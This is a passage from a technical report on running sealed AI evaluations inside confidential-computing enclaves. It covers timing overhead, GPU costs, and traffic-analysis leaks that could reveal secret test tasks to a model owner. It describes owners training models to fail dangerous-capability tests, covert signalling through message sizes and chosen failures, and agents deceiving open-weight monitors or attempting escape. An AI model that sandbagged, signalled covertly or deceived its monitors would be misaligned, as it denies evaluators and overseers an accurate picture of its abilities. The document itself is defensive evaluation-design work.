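Researchers also differ in what they count as time outside the model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that work outside the model took 55 to 60% of the time in 144 runs on software engineering tasks. Most of that was start-up, although the total is similar to TraceLab's. Starting the container and the agent program took 31 to 48% of the time, and the tools took 13 to 24%. Excluding start-up, tools took 20% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash. The start-up time came mainly from preparing large container images, which an evaluator could do before timing begins.

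A slow model also makes the tools' share of the time look small. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) found that screenshots and clicks took only 1 to 3% of the time for agents operating desktop programs. When Chang and colleagues tested another agent on tasks from the same benchmark, the desktop took more than 70%. The agents in the first study called large commercial models several times per step, usually with the whole history attached, which probably explains much of the difference. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the balance also shifted with the load on the model server, even though the desktop stayed the same. When the server handled four requests together instead of one, each token took 30 milliseconds instead of 7, and the model became the slowest part.

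An evaluator therefore can't apply one study's percentage to another server. Zheng and colleagues' tasks are probably the closest match for the 60-turn repair. In those tasks, running the project's tests took 45 to 73% of the agents' shell time.

### A formula for the run time

Suppose a run has n turns, and in each turn the model generates for g seconds and the tools run for x seconds. Each crossing of the boundary has a fixed cost of a seconds, for example for encryption and for passing through a proxy. It also has a cost that grows with the size of the message. If all the messages together contain D megabytes and the channel carries b megabytes per second, the run takes this many seconds:

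T = n × (g + x + 2a) + D / b

The formula leaves out start-up, including the time to boot confidential machines, and assumes that each turn waits for the one before it.

With TraceLab's averages, g is 11.5 seconds and x is 16.8 seconds, so the model and tools need 1,698 seconds for 60 turns, or about 28 minutes. If each crossing takes 10 milliseconds, the 120 crossings add 1.2 seconds. The 7.3 megabytes of text estimated earlier for this run add 0.07 seconds on a channel that carries 100 megabytes per second. The two delays total less than 0.1% of the run. TraceLab's conversations grew almost twice as fast as the earlier estimate assumed, but doubling the 0.07 seconds would still keep the total below 0.1%.

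The repair could take much less than 28 minutes, since Zheng and colleagues' runs averaged 6 minutes with one model and 11 with the other. Even if the 60 turns took only 6 minutes, the crossings would add less than 0.4% to that time.

The 10-millisecond figure may be too low for some designs. In the Airlock test described earlier, moving the supervision of files and network connections to a second protected machine added 0.24 seconds to the average local tool call. Over 60 turns, this would add about 14 seconds, which is still less than 1% of a 28-minute run. Deliberate delays to disguise the timing of messages could add more time.

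### Screenshots and distant data centres

An agent that works through screenshots sends far more data. Suppose each screenshot is 1 megabyte. The agents that Abhyankar and colleagues tested resend all earlier screenshots when they plan the next step, so 60 such requests would carry 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 megabytes. If the model server kept the earlier images, the agent would send each one only once, for a total of 60 megabytes.

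Distance increases the fixed delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message needs at least 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres. The table shows the time the boundary adds to 60 turns, first for two compartments on the same site and then for two distant data centres with a slower link.

| Data crossing the boundary | Same site (10 ms, 100 MB per second) | Distant data centres (50 ms, 10 MB per second) |
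|---|---|---|
| Text, 7.3 MB | 1.3 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Screenshots sent once, 60 MB | 1.8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Screenshots resent with every request, 1,830 MB | 19.5 seconds | 189 seconds |

Resending every screenshot over the slow link would add more than three minutes, so it would be worth changing the harness and the server to store earlier images in that case. The harness should also keep one encrypted connection open for the whole run, because opening a new one for each turn would add at least two round trips, or 12 seconds over 60 turns at this distance. All these delays would grow in proportion if the agent called the model more than once per step.

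The boundary would add much more delay if it separated components that exchange a lot of data. Chang and colleagues put the language model, embedding model and document database of a search application on three separate machines. With ten requests at a time, the network became congested and transfers took 67.5% of the total time. Putting the embedding model and the database on the same machine made the application up to 4.5 times faster. A sealed test would avoid this problem by keeping both in the evaluator's compartment.

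### The cost of confidential graphics processors

Confidential mode on the graphics processors can add far more time than the boundary does. The Gemini pilot's figure of less than 5% is NVIDIA's own, from 2023. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested the H100, the processor used in the pilot, and found that confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens generated per second) by 4 to 8%. This is close to the 5 to 7% that Pour Demain measured for ordinary use of a much larger model.

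*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on a server with NVIDIA's newer B200 processors. A well-configured system lost only 1 to 3% of its throughput, but standard serving software lost 30 to 40% because of avoidable settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful.

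They trace the loss to two delays. The first is a fixed delay each time the main processor starts an operation on the graphics processor. When the server handles many requests together, each operation does more work, so the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of the total time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200, where the overhead was high for a few short requests and fell as their number and length grew. The second delay occurs when several graphics processors share a model, because they constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between processors, and confidential mode encrypts this traffic. A test on a single processor, like the Gemini pilot, can't measure this second delay, which most frontier models would incur.

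In the 60-turn repair, the model generates for 690 seconds in total. If the loss of throughput slows every turn equally, a 3% loss adds 21 seconds and an 8% loss adds a minute. A loss of 30 to 40% adds about five to eight minutes, hundreds of times as long as the crossings take on a single site. If the serving code is secret, the evaluator can't inspect the settings, but before loading its tasks it can measure the speed with dummy prompts and agree on a minimum with the owner.

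### While a tool is running

The model can't continue a run until the tool result arrives, so with TraceLab's averages, a server handling only one run would be idle 59% of the time.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to use this waiting time in *SPORK*. Their software has the model predict its next tool call while it is still reasoning, and starts the tool early if the prediction looks reliable. On GAIA, this cut the time within which 95% of queries finished from 132 to 108 seconds. At the start of the reasoning, the model predicted the right tool 98% of the time on GAIA, but the exact arguments only about 8% of the time. Starting a tool early would be safe for a local search engine but risky for a shell. SPORK discards the result of a wrong guess, but a wrong shell command might already have changed the repository.

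A simpler solution is to run many attempts at once. At 28 minutes per attempt, a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would take almost ten days if the attempts ran one after another, but about a day if ten ran in parallel. The attempts could all use the same model server while their sandboxes stayed on separate physical machines, to prevent agents from signalling through a shared processor.

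The server then has to store the context of every waiting run, which is the intermediate calculations for all the text so far. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 gigabytes for a single Claude Code session with the model DeepSeek-V4. Zhu and colleagues estimate the ratio of waiting contexts to active ones by dividing the time a session waits for people and tools by the time the model spends generating. In a test without people, TraceLab's averages give a ratio of 16.8 / 11.5, or about 1.5, so for every ten runs that are generating, about 15 more would be taking up memory while their tools run.

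Pour Demain's model, GLM-5.1, would need about 744 of the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight H200s if each parameter took one byte. The rest could hold the contexts of about 35 runs at 11 gigabytes each, and about 14 of those runs would be generating at any moment. These figures are rough because context size depends on the model and the length of the conversation.

Performance drops sharply when the memory runs out. Yuan and colleagues ran agents on command-line tasks with a 27-billion-parameter model on two H100s. With up to 15 agents at a time, the server could reuse 99% of the text it had already processed. With up to 20, it could reuse only 17%, because it kept deleting contexts that it soon needed again. The server then generated 17 tokens per second for each request instead of 30, so adding five agents probably made the whole test slower.

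The parties should find this limit with dummy tasks in confidential mode, where it may be lower. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. The server could move waiting contexts to ordinary memory, but confidential mode slows these transfers by requiring extra copies.

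Long tool calls cause a related problem. In TraceLab, the commercial services sometimes deleted a context after a five-minute pause, and almost always did so after an hour. The server then had to process the whole conversation again. In a sealed test, the owner could keep every context until its run ends, if there is enough memory.

Parallel runs also strain the evaluator's compartment. Zheng and colleagues calculate that 128 gigabytes of memory would hold only 32 to 64 of their containers at peak use, even though the processor would be mostly idle. Chang and colleagues ran the same installation task in eight containers at once. It took 54 seconds when each container had its own 16 processor cores, but 66 seconds when the eight containers shared all 128 cores.

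### When delay changes the score

If the evaluator limits turns or tokens, a slower system normally delays the score without changing it. The exceptions are tasks that depend on timing and commands that exceed their time limit because the sandbox is overloaded. The harness should time commands inside the evaluator's compartment, so that time spent crossing between compartments doesn't count toward the limit.

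Wiedmann and colleagues instead gave their agents a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and 19.3% of the runs in the main experiment ran out of time and received no score. For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, the time limit affected the score more than anything else they varied, including how much information the agent received about the task. Average scores under the different limits differed by 1.6 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs.

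More time did not always raise average scores. The smallest of three Qwen models finished more often with 20 minutes than with 5, but its average score fell, partly because weaker runs finished and counted towards the average. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a delay by adding a fixed number of points.

Sonnet 5 needed only about 14 turns per run, so crossings of 10 milliseconds would use 0.3 seconds of a five-minute limit. A badly configured server would add much more time. The model generated for about 27% of the run time, so a 40% loss of throughput would lengthen a five-minute run by 54 seconds. Runs that would have finished in the last minute would fail.

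The evaluator could avoid the problem by limiting turns instead of minutes. Wiedmann and colleagues decided against this because a turn can involve anything from reading a file to training a model. A limit on tokens would not restrict tool time either.

A corrected clock might be a better option. The harness would count the time the agent's tools ran, plus the time the model would have needed at an agreed speed. At 50 tokens per second, 500 tokens of output would count as ten seconds, however long the sealed server took. Crossings and waits for a busy server would not count. The evaluator could count the tokens itself unless the owner encrypts the model's reasoning. In that case the owner would have to report the number, and could gain extra time by reporting too few. The evaluator could roughly check the reported number against the size of the encrypted block.

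Tools may also run more slowly in a confidential machine. To measure this, the evaluator could replay the same recorded commands inside and outside the sealed system and adjust the charge for tool time by the ratio of the two times. Times are easier to compare than scores, because scores vary so much. Among the genuine attempts in Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration.

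The agreed speed should depend on what the time limit represents. If it represents how long an attacker has before the defenders respond, the clock should use the speed of the owner's commercial service, because a real attacker would have that speed. If it only keeps the cost of the test down, the evaluator can allow more time. In both cases, the evaluator should publish the share of runs that ran out of time and, if possible, the scores under several limits, so that readers can see whether a small delay would have changed the result.

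## AgentPrint and related experiments: what traffic tells the model owner

Whoever operates the machines in a sealed test can time how long the model generates and how long the tools run, even though encryption hides the text. Researchers have shown that such timings, together with message sizes, reveal a lot about the users of ordinary AI services. Nobody has published such an attack on a boundary between two enclaves, so applying these results to a sealed test is an inference.

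### Three views of one run

The model owner's code, the owner's staff and the hardware operator each have access to different information. The serving code in the model compartment reads every prompt and tool result in plaintext, and only the egress block keeps that text inside. The owner's staff should see none of it and should receive only the result that both parties agreed to release.

The host (whoever operates the hardware) can't read the enclaves' memory, but it can see when each machine is busy, how long a run lasts and, at least from power consumption, how hard the graphics processors are working. If the compartments exchange encrypted messages over a network, the host also sees the size, direction and time of each one. If they use protected shared memory instead, as in AgenTEE, the host probably couldn't measure the messages directly, but it would still control when each machine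 runs.

A neutral cloud company might have little use for this information. But the model owner may also be the host, as Google was in the Gemini pilot, and then its staff can take their time studying the traffic. The owner's serving code could even help them by sending signals the host can see.

### AgentPrint: recognising an agent from outside

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an eavesdropper can tell which agent somebody is using. Its system, AgentPrint, monitors the encrypted traffic between a user's browser and ChatGPT. The agents were 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each agent and collected 7,311 usable recordings.

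AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. A neural network then learns which patterns belong to which agent. People can see some of these patterns by looking at the traffic. A web search produces one burst of data for the retrieval and another for the summary, while an image generator sends a short text, pauses and then sends a large file.

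AgentPrint identified the agents with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1. AgentPrint also sorted the traffic into five kinds of behaviour, such as calling an outside service, analysing a document or producing an image. The F1 score for this task is 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

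The 0.866 score includes traffic to other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation. Without that traffic, the score was 0.824, which is the better comparison for a sealed system that contacts no outside sites. In other respects, a boundary might reveal more than a ChatGPT connection, because ChatGPT's tools run on OpenAI's side and the traffic AgentPrint records reflects only their effect on the answer. In a sealed test, every tool call and result could cross the boundary as a separate message.

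The test recordings used new prompts, but they came from the same 50 agents that AgentPrint had learned to identify. When Zhang and colleagues added 166 other agents, the score fell only slightly, to 0.848. For these agents, AgentPrint could at best report that they were none of the 50. An owner with a similar system could therefore recognise a test suite it had recorded before, but could not identify a new one.

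### Task types in the 2026 benchmark

An owner might still recognise what kind of task a new test contains. The best evidence comes from recordings of encrypted traffic that Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published in September 2026 in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on shared tasks. The abstract gives the number of team runs as 2,838, while the data description gives 3,970 usable runs.

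The prompts fell into six categories, including summaries, code and mathematics. A classifier using only the model's response put prompts it had never seen into the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics, because they produce similar step-by-step answers.

The team runs are closer to a sealed test because the observer watched the messages between the agents and their model, which are also the messages that cross the boundary in a sealed test. The tasks fell into ten categories of 15 each, including bug fixing, database work, contract analysis and medical questions. The classifier identified the category of unseen tasks 85 to 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With all size information removed, it still reached 54 to 59% using the timing and order of events. Padding every message to the same size would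 therefore leave part of the leak in place.

The classifier always had to choose one of the ten categories, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do with an eleventh. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on teams whose members talked directly to one another and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An owner that trained a classifier on recordings of its own harness might have similar trouble with the evaluator's. All the teams used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The categories were also very different from one another, so telling two kinds of software repair apart would probably be harder.

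### Whisper Leak: the topic of a conversation

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers of 28 commercial models. They then trained a classifier on 80 of the money laundering questions and tested whether it recognised the other 20.

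For 17 of the models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms. If there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, the researchers projected that the classifier could still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. The attack works on new phrasings, but only for a topic the eavesdropper has chosen and collected examples of in advance.

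Whisper Leak depends on streaming, in which a service sends each word or part of a word as soon as the model produces it. The attack uses the pattern formed by the sizes of these small packets and the intervals between them. Streaming is useful to a person reading along, but a harness can't run a command until it has all of it. The model compartment can therefore hold each response until it is complete and send it as one message.

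The length of the response would still be visible. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave their prompt classifier only the total volume of the response, its accuracy fell from 67% to 37%. That is still about twice as good as guessing, and 60 responses contain more clues than a single response.

### What the owner could learn from the 60-turn repair

Encryption changes the size of a message by only a small, constant amount, so the host could work out much of the timing and size of the steps in the repair. Suppose the request for turn 13 is 52 kilobytes, the response is half a kilobyte, and the next request, 40 seconds later, is 56 kilobytes. The host can tell that the tool took about 40 seconds. Because each request repeats the whole conversation, the host can also subtract the old request and the response from the new request to find that the tool returned about 3.5 kilobytes.

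Sixty such pairs would give a fair idea of which tools the agent used. Reading a file takes almost no time, while running the project's tests takes longer, and about the same time after each edit. A screenshot is far larger than any command output, so work in a browser would stand out. Looking up the documentation page would be harder to spot if the agent received the page as text. Inspect's 16-kilobyte limit on tool results also makes all large outputs look alike.

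Many of these guesses would be uncertain, because a 40-second command might be a test run, a build or a package installation. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) met a related problem when they tried to find unapproved agents on company computers. They built ordinary programs that behaved like agents but connected to services without AI. Two rules based only on the pattern of processes and connections flagged all of these programs as agents.

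The type of task would be easier to infer, particularly if the evaluator attempts each task several times. If a classifier is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five guesses will be right 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a task that looks unusual on one attempt will probably look unusual on the others.

Success would be harder to infer from traffic, and none of the three experiments tried to infer it. An agent that stops at turn 43 has probably judged the task complete, while one that uses all 60 turns may have failed. The host could also observe how long the hidden tests run afterwards. But an agent can stop early with a wrong solution or need all 60 turns to reach a correct one.

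Repetition would be the easiest to detect. Each attempt at the repair begins with the same instructions, tool definitions and task description, so the first requests of all five attempts would be exactly the same size. A test with 100 tasks would produce a list of 100 sizes. If the evaluator ran the same test on next year's model, the owner could compare the two lists and recognise the test without machine learning.

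The server's cache might give the same information. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which a service answered noticeably faster when it had already processed the beginning of a prompt. The second attempt at a task would also be faster unless the enclave erased its cache between attempts.

### How an owner could use this

In a sealed test, the owner already knows a test is running, but the traffic could also show which test it is and what it contains.

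An owner that saw long software repairs with frequent test runs could train its next model on similar work. Some of the improvement would be real, but the score might rise more than the model's ability on other tasks. If the test measured dangerous capabilities, the owner could instead train the model to fail at that kind of task.

The owner could also try to recognise the evaluator on its public service. An evaluator might send ordinary-looking requests through a customer account to check that the service uses the same model as the sealed test. If the owner knew the typical timing of requests from the evaluator's harness, it could pick them out and answer them with a different version of the model. Research suggests that agent software is recognisable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a system that identified which of 36 models was behind a coding agent from how it solved specially designed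 tasks, and a study that distinguished web agent frameworks by their network and browser behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to hide. Many evaluators announce that they test software skills or knowledge of biological weapons, so a leak of the task type would do them little harm. It is more serious if the model owner can recognise a repeated test, because a score that rises between two runs may then reflect preparation.

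### The arithmetic of disguise

Padding, which adds meaningless data to a message, can hide its true size. For example, the parties could allow responses of only four sizes. This would remove most accidental clues, but the owner could still write serving code that signals deliberately. The code has access to the task and could lengthen a response to reach a chosen size. The extra data could be hidden in a block of encrypted reasoning, since the evaluator can't check its contents.

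Choosing one of four sizes conveys two bits, so sixty responses can carry up to 120 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 known tasks takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), or five responses. If the owner doesn't already know the tasks, the responses must spell out the text itself, and 120 bits is only 15 bytes, or about two words. But a test with 500 runs of sixty responses each could carry 60,000 bits, or 7,500 bytes, which is enough for more than a thousand words of a secret task description.

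If only one message size is permitted, the model owner learns nothing from the sizes. Padding messages to a fixed size adds little transfer time. The 60 requests in the repair add up to about 7.3 megabytes. If every request were padded to 256 kilobytes and every response to 64, the total would be about 19 megabytes. On a channel that carries 100 megabytes per second, this would add about a tenth of a second to the whole run.

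Hiding timing adds more overhead. Suppose messages may cross the boundary only once every five seconds. A message that becomes ready at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average, so 120 crossings add about 300 seconds. This would lengthen a 28-minute run by 18% and a six-minute run by 83%.

The schedule works only if a message crosses in every slot. Otherwise the host could count the empty slots and learn that a tool ran for about 40 seconds. The boundary has to send dummy messages in both directions whenever it has nothing real to send. A 33-minute run would need about 400 messages each way, totaling about 130 megabytes.

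If the traffic never varies, a shorter interval hides just as much. With one slot per second, the average wait would fall to half a second and the total wait to 60 seconds, while the traffic would grow to about 560 megabytes. Two compartments on the same site could easily handle that, but the parties might prefer the slower schedule between distant data centres.

The owner's serving code must not control padding or timing, because it could use either one to signal. The outer layer, which both parties have read, should control them instead. That layer should also pad and time the evaluator's requests, which would otherwise reveal the size of tool results.

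Even if the traffic revealed nothing, the host could still see the load on the graphics processor. In a single run with TraceLab's average times, the processor would be idle 59% of the time, and the host could see when each tool started and stopped. Generating dummy text during those pauses would hide this but require almost two and a half times as much computation. Running ten attempts at once takes less computation than adding dummy text, and the overlapping loads are difficult to separate.

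The length of each run is another clue. The parties could hide it by giving every run a fixed slot of 45 minutes and sending dummy messages from when the agent finishes until the slot ends. With ten runs at a time, a test of 500 runs would take about 38 hours, compared with about 28 if each run ended after 33 minutes. Runs that needed more than 45 minutes would fail, so the parties would have to choose the slot length carefully.

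### Defences that researchers have tested

The tested defences are weaker than a fixed schedule. McDonald and Bar Or tested three on GPT-4o mini, which was especially hard to protect. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two others against a classifier that identifies the model. The percentages come from different measures, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Defence | What the attacker inferred | Success without defence (%) | Success with defence (%) | Cost or side effect |
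|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic | 97.5 | 92.9 | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Topic | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text arrives in larger pieces |
| Dummy packets at random times | Topic | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |
| Rewording the prompt | Model | 93.2 | 69.5 | A different prompt |
| Changing the temperature | Model | 93.2 | 75.0 to 88.8 | Different model behaviour |

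Sending several tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models, where groups of five removed most of the risk. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections in 2025 after the researchers warned them. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to their streamed responses.

An evaluator can't really use the last two defences, because rewording a task or changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, would change what the test measures. Neither experiment covered the type of task, which is what an evaluator would want to hide.

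McDonald and Bar Or describe uniform packet sizes and fixed sending rates as strong protection but prefer dummy packets, because a chatbot's users notice delays. An evaluator has no users waiting for replies, so it can use the stronger method. McDonald and Bar Or also mention NetShaper, which shapes traffic at regular intervals and gives a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. With it, the parties could choose how much delay to accept in return for more secrecy. AgentPrint discusses similar defences but leaves a thorough evaluation to later work.

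### When the host can recover the text

All these defences rely on the host seeing only the outside of the enclave, but in some cases it can recover the text of a prompt. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens by looking up pieces of text in tables. The tables are in protected memory, so the host can't read them, but it may be able to observe which parts the tokenizer uses and work out the prompt from that. *TDXRay*, by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google, demonstrated this on Intel's TDX, reconstructing prompts that were more than 90% similar to the originals.

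The chip makers regard such attacks as a matter for software. In *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice about the research, Intel says that programs inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following its guidelines. AMD, in a notice also titled *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of its protection.

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to hide which table entries the tokenizer uses. It keeps several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffles them in the background. A standard method of hiding memory accesses had made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. With OTRO, three of the four models tested started responding as quickly as without protection on prompts of realistic length. OTRO doesn't hide the length of the prompt, so the researchers suggest grouping requests into size classes.

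Other parts of the serving software can leak too. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts and responses from a program that saves time by skipping inactive parts of the model. Their attack requires a copy of the weights, which a model owner has but most hosts don't. It applies to one kind of serving software running on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't show that a frontier model on graphics processors would leak the same way.

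The fixes for these leaks belong in the owner's serving code, which the evaluator may not be allowed to read. An owner that is also the host would have no reason to install them. The evaluator could insist on an open-source tokenizer with this protection, though the vocabulary might be a trade secret. It is simpler to let a company that has neither the weights nor a stake in the result operate the machine.

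Physical access is another reason to use a neutral host. According to CyberInsider, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built equipment for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between processor and memory. Their attack, TEE.fail, extracts keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and undermines attestation. A model owner with the machine in its own building could try this unobserved, and scheduling the messages would not prevent it.

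### Crash logs, bills and scores

Some information leaves the sealed system because the parties need it. If the serving program crashes, for example, the owner's engineers will want to know why. A full memory dump could contain the evaluator's source code, and even a short error message may include part of the prompt or its exact length. The parties could instead agree on 16 error codes, which reveal at most four bits per crash, and have the enclave destroy everything else. The engineers would then have to reproduce the fault with dummy tasks.

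Bills can be just as revealing. Commercial services charge for the tokens in each request and response, so an itemised bill for the repair would list the lengths of all 60 turns, which the padding was meant to hide. A fixed price for the whole test reveals almost nothing, and a single total for 500 runs reveals only their average size. If the host charges by the hour, the parties should reserve the machines for a fixed period and pay for all of it.

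The owner also learns something about the tasks from the score. A test with 100 tasks has 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so one score conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A list of which tasks the model passed conveys up to 100 bits, and separate results for five attempts at each task convey up to 500. The owner's serving code could even encode a message in such a list by making the model fail chosen tasks.

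A single score reveals little, but an owner that tests 20 versions of a model receives up to 20 times as much information. The owner could keep whichever changes raise the score and gradually fit the model to a test it has never seen. The evaluator can limit the number of versions and round the results. Rounding a score out of 100 to the nearest five points leaves 21 possible values, so each score reveals at most 4.4 bits.

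Rounding and short reports also make the test less useful. An owner that learns only that its model scored 65 doesn't know what to improve, and the public can't judge whether the tasks were fair. The evaluator could release more detail about tasks it plans to retire, since it no longer needs to protect them.

### Who watches a dangerous agent?

Every measure that hides the test also hides the agent's behaviour from the model's owner, the company that knows the model best. After the incidents of summer 2026, the owner has good reason to watch a model that can break into other systems. The owner's weights are on the same hardware, and the owner may be held responsible for any damage. In a fully sealed test, the owner couldn't look for attacks that show up only across many requests, and fixed schedules would remove any hint that an agent was unusually busy.

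The egress block protects outsiders but not the harness, the hidden tests or the boundary, so somebody or something has to be able to stop the agent.

The owner could put an automatic monitor in the model compartment, where it would see the full conversation and perhaps the model's internal activations. The monitor could be able to stop a run but have no way to explain why. This would still leak a little information. A run can stop after any of 60 turns or not at all, so whether and when it stops conveys up to 5.9 bits, or about 3,000 bits over 500 runs.

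The boundary could hide that moment by stopping the tools at once but sending dummy messages until the run's slot ends. If the owner received only the total number of stops at the end of the test, it would learn at most 9 bits, but it would learn of an escape attempt hours late. The parties might therefore allow a few immediate alarms, perhaps three in the whole test, for attempts to break out of a compartment.

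Monitoring by the evaluator fits the division of secrets better. The harness already receives each command before the sandbox runs it, so a monitor in the evaluator's compartment could block a dangerous command without revealing anything to the owner. It could also look across all 500 runs for warning signs that a monitor checking one conversation at a time would miss.

However, a stronger agent might deceive an open-weight monitor, just as it might deceive an open-weight judge, and the monitor couldn't read encrypted reasoning. Human reviewers would notice more, but they would have to see transcripts during the test, so the owner would have to let the model's outputs leave the sealed system.

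The evaluator also has a reason to stop the test too late, because it wants to find out how far the agent can get. The parties should therefore write the stopping rules before the test and try them out with a harmless agent that deliberately breaks them. They could also agree on what happens after an alarm. For example, one named person from each side could read the relevant part of the transcript under a confidentiality agreement. The owner would learn what its model had done, and the evaluator would retire the task because it was no longer secret.
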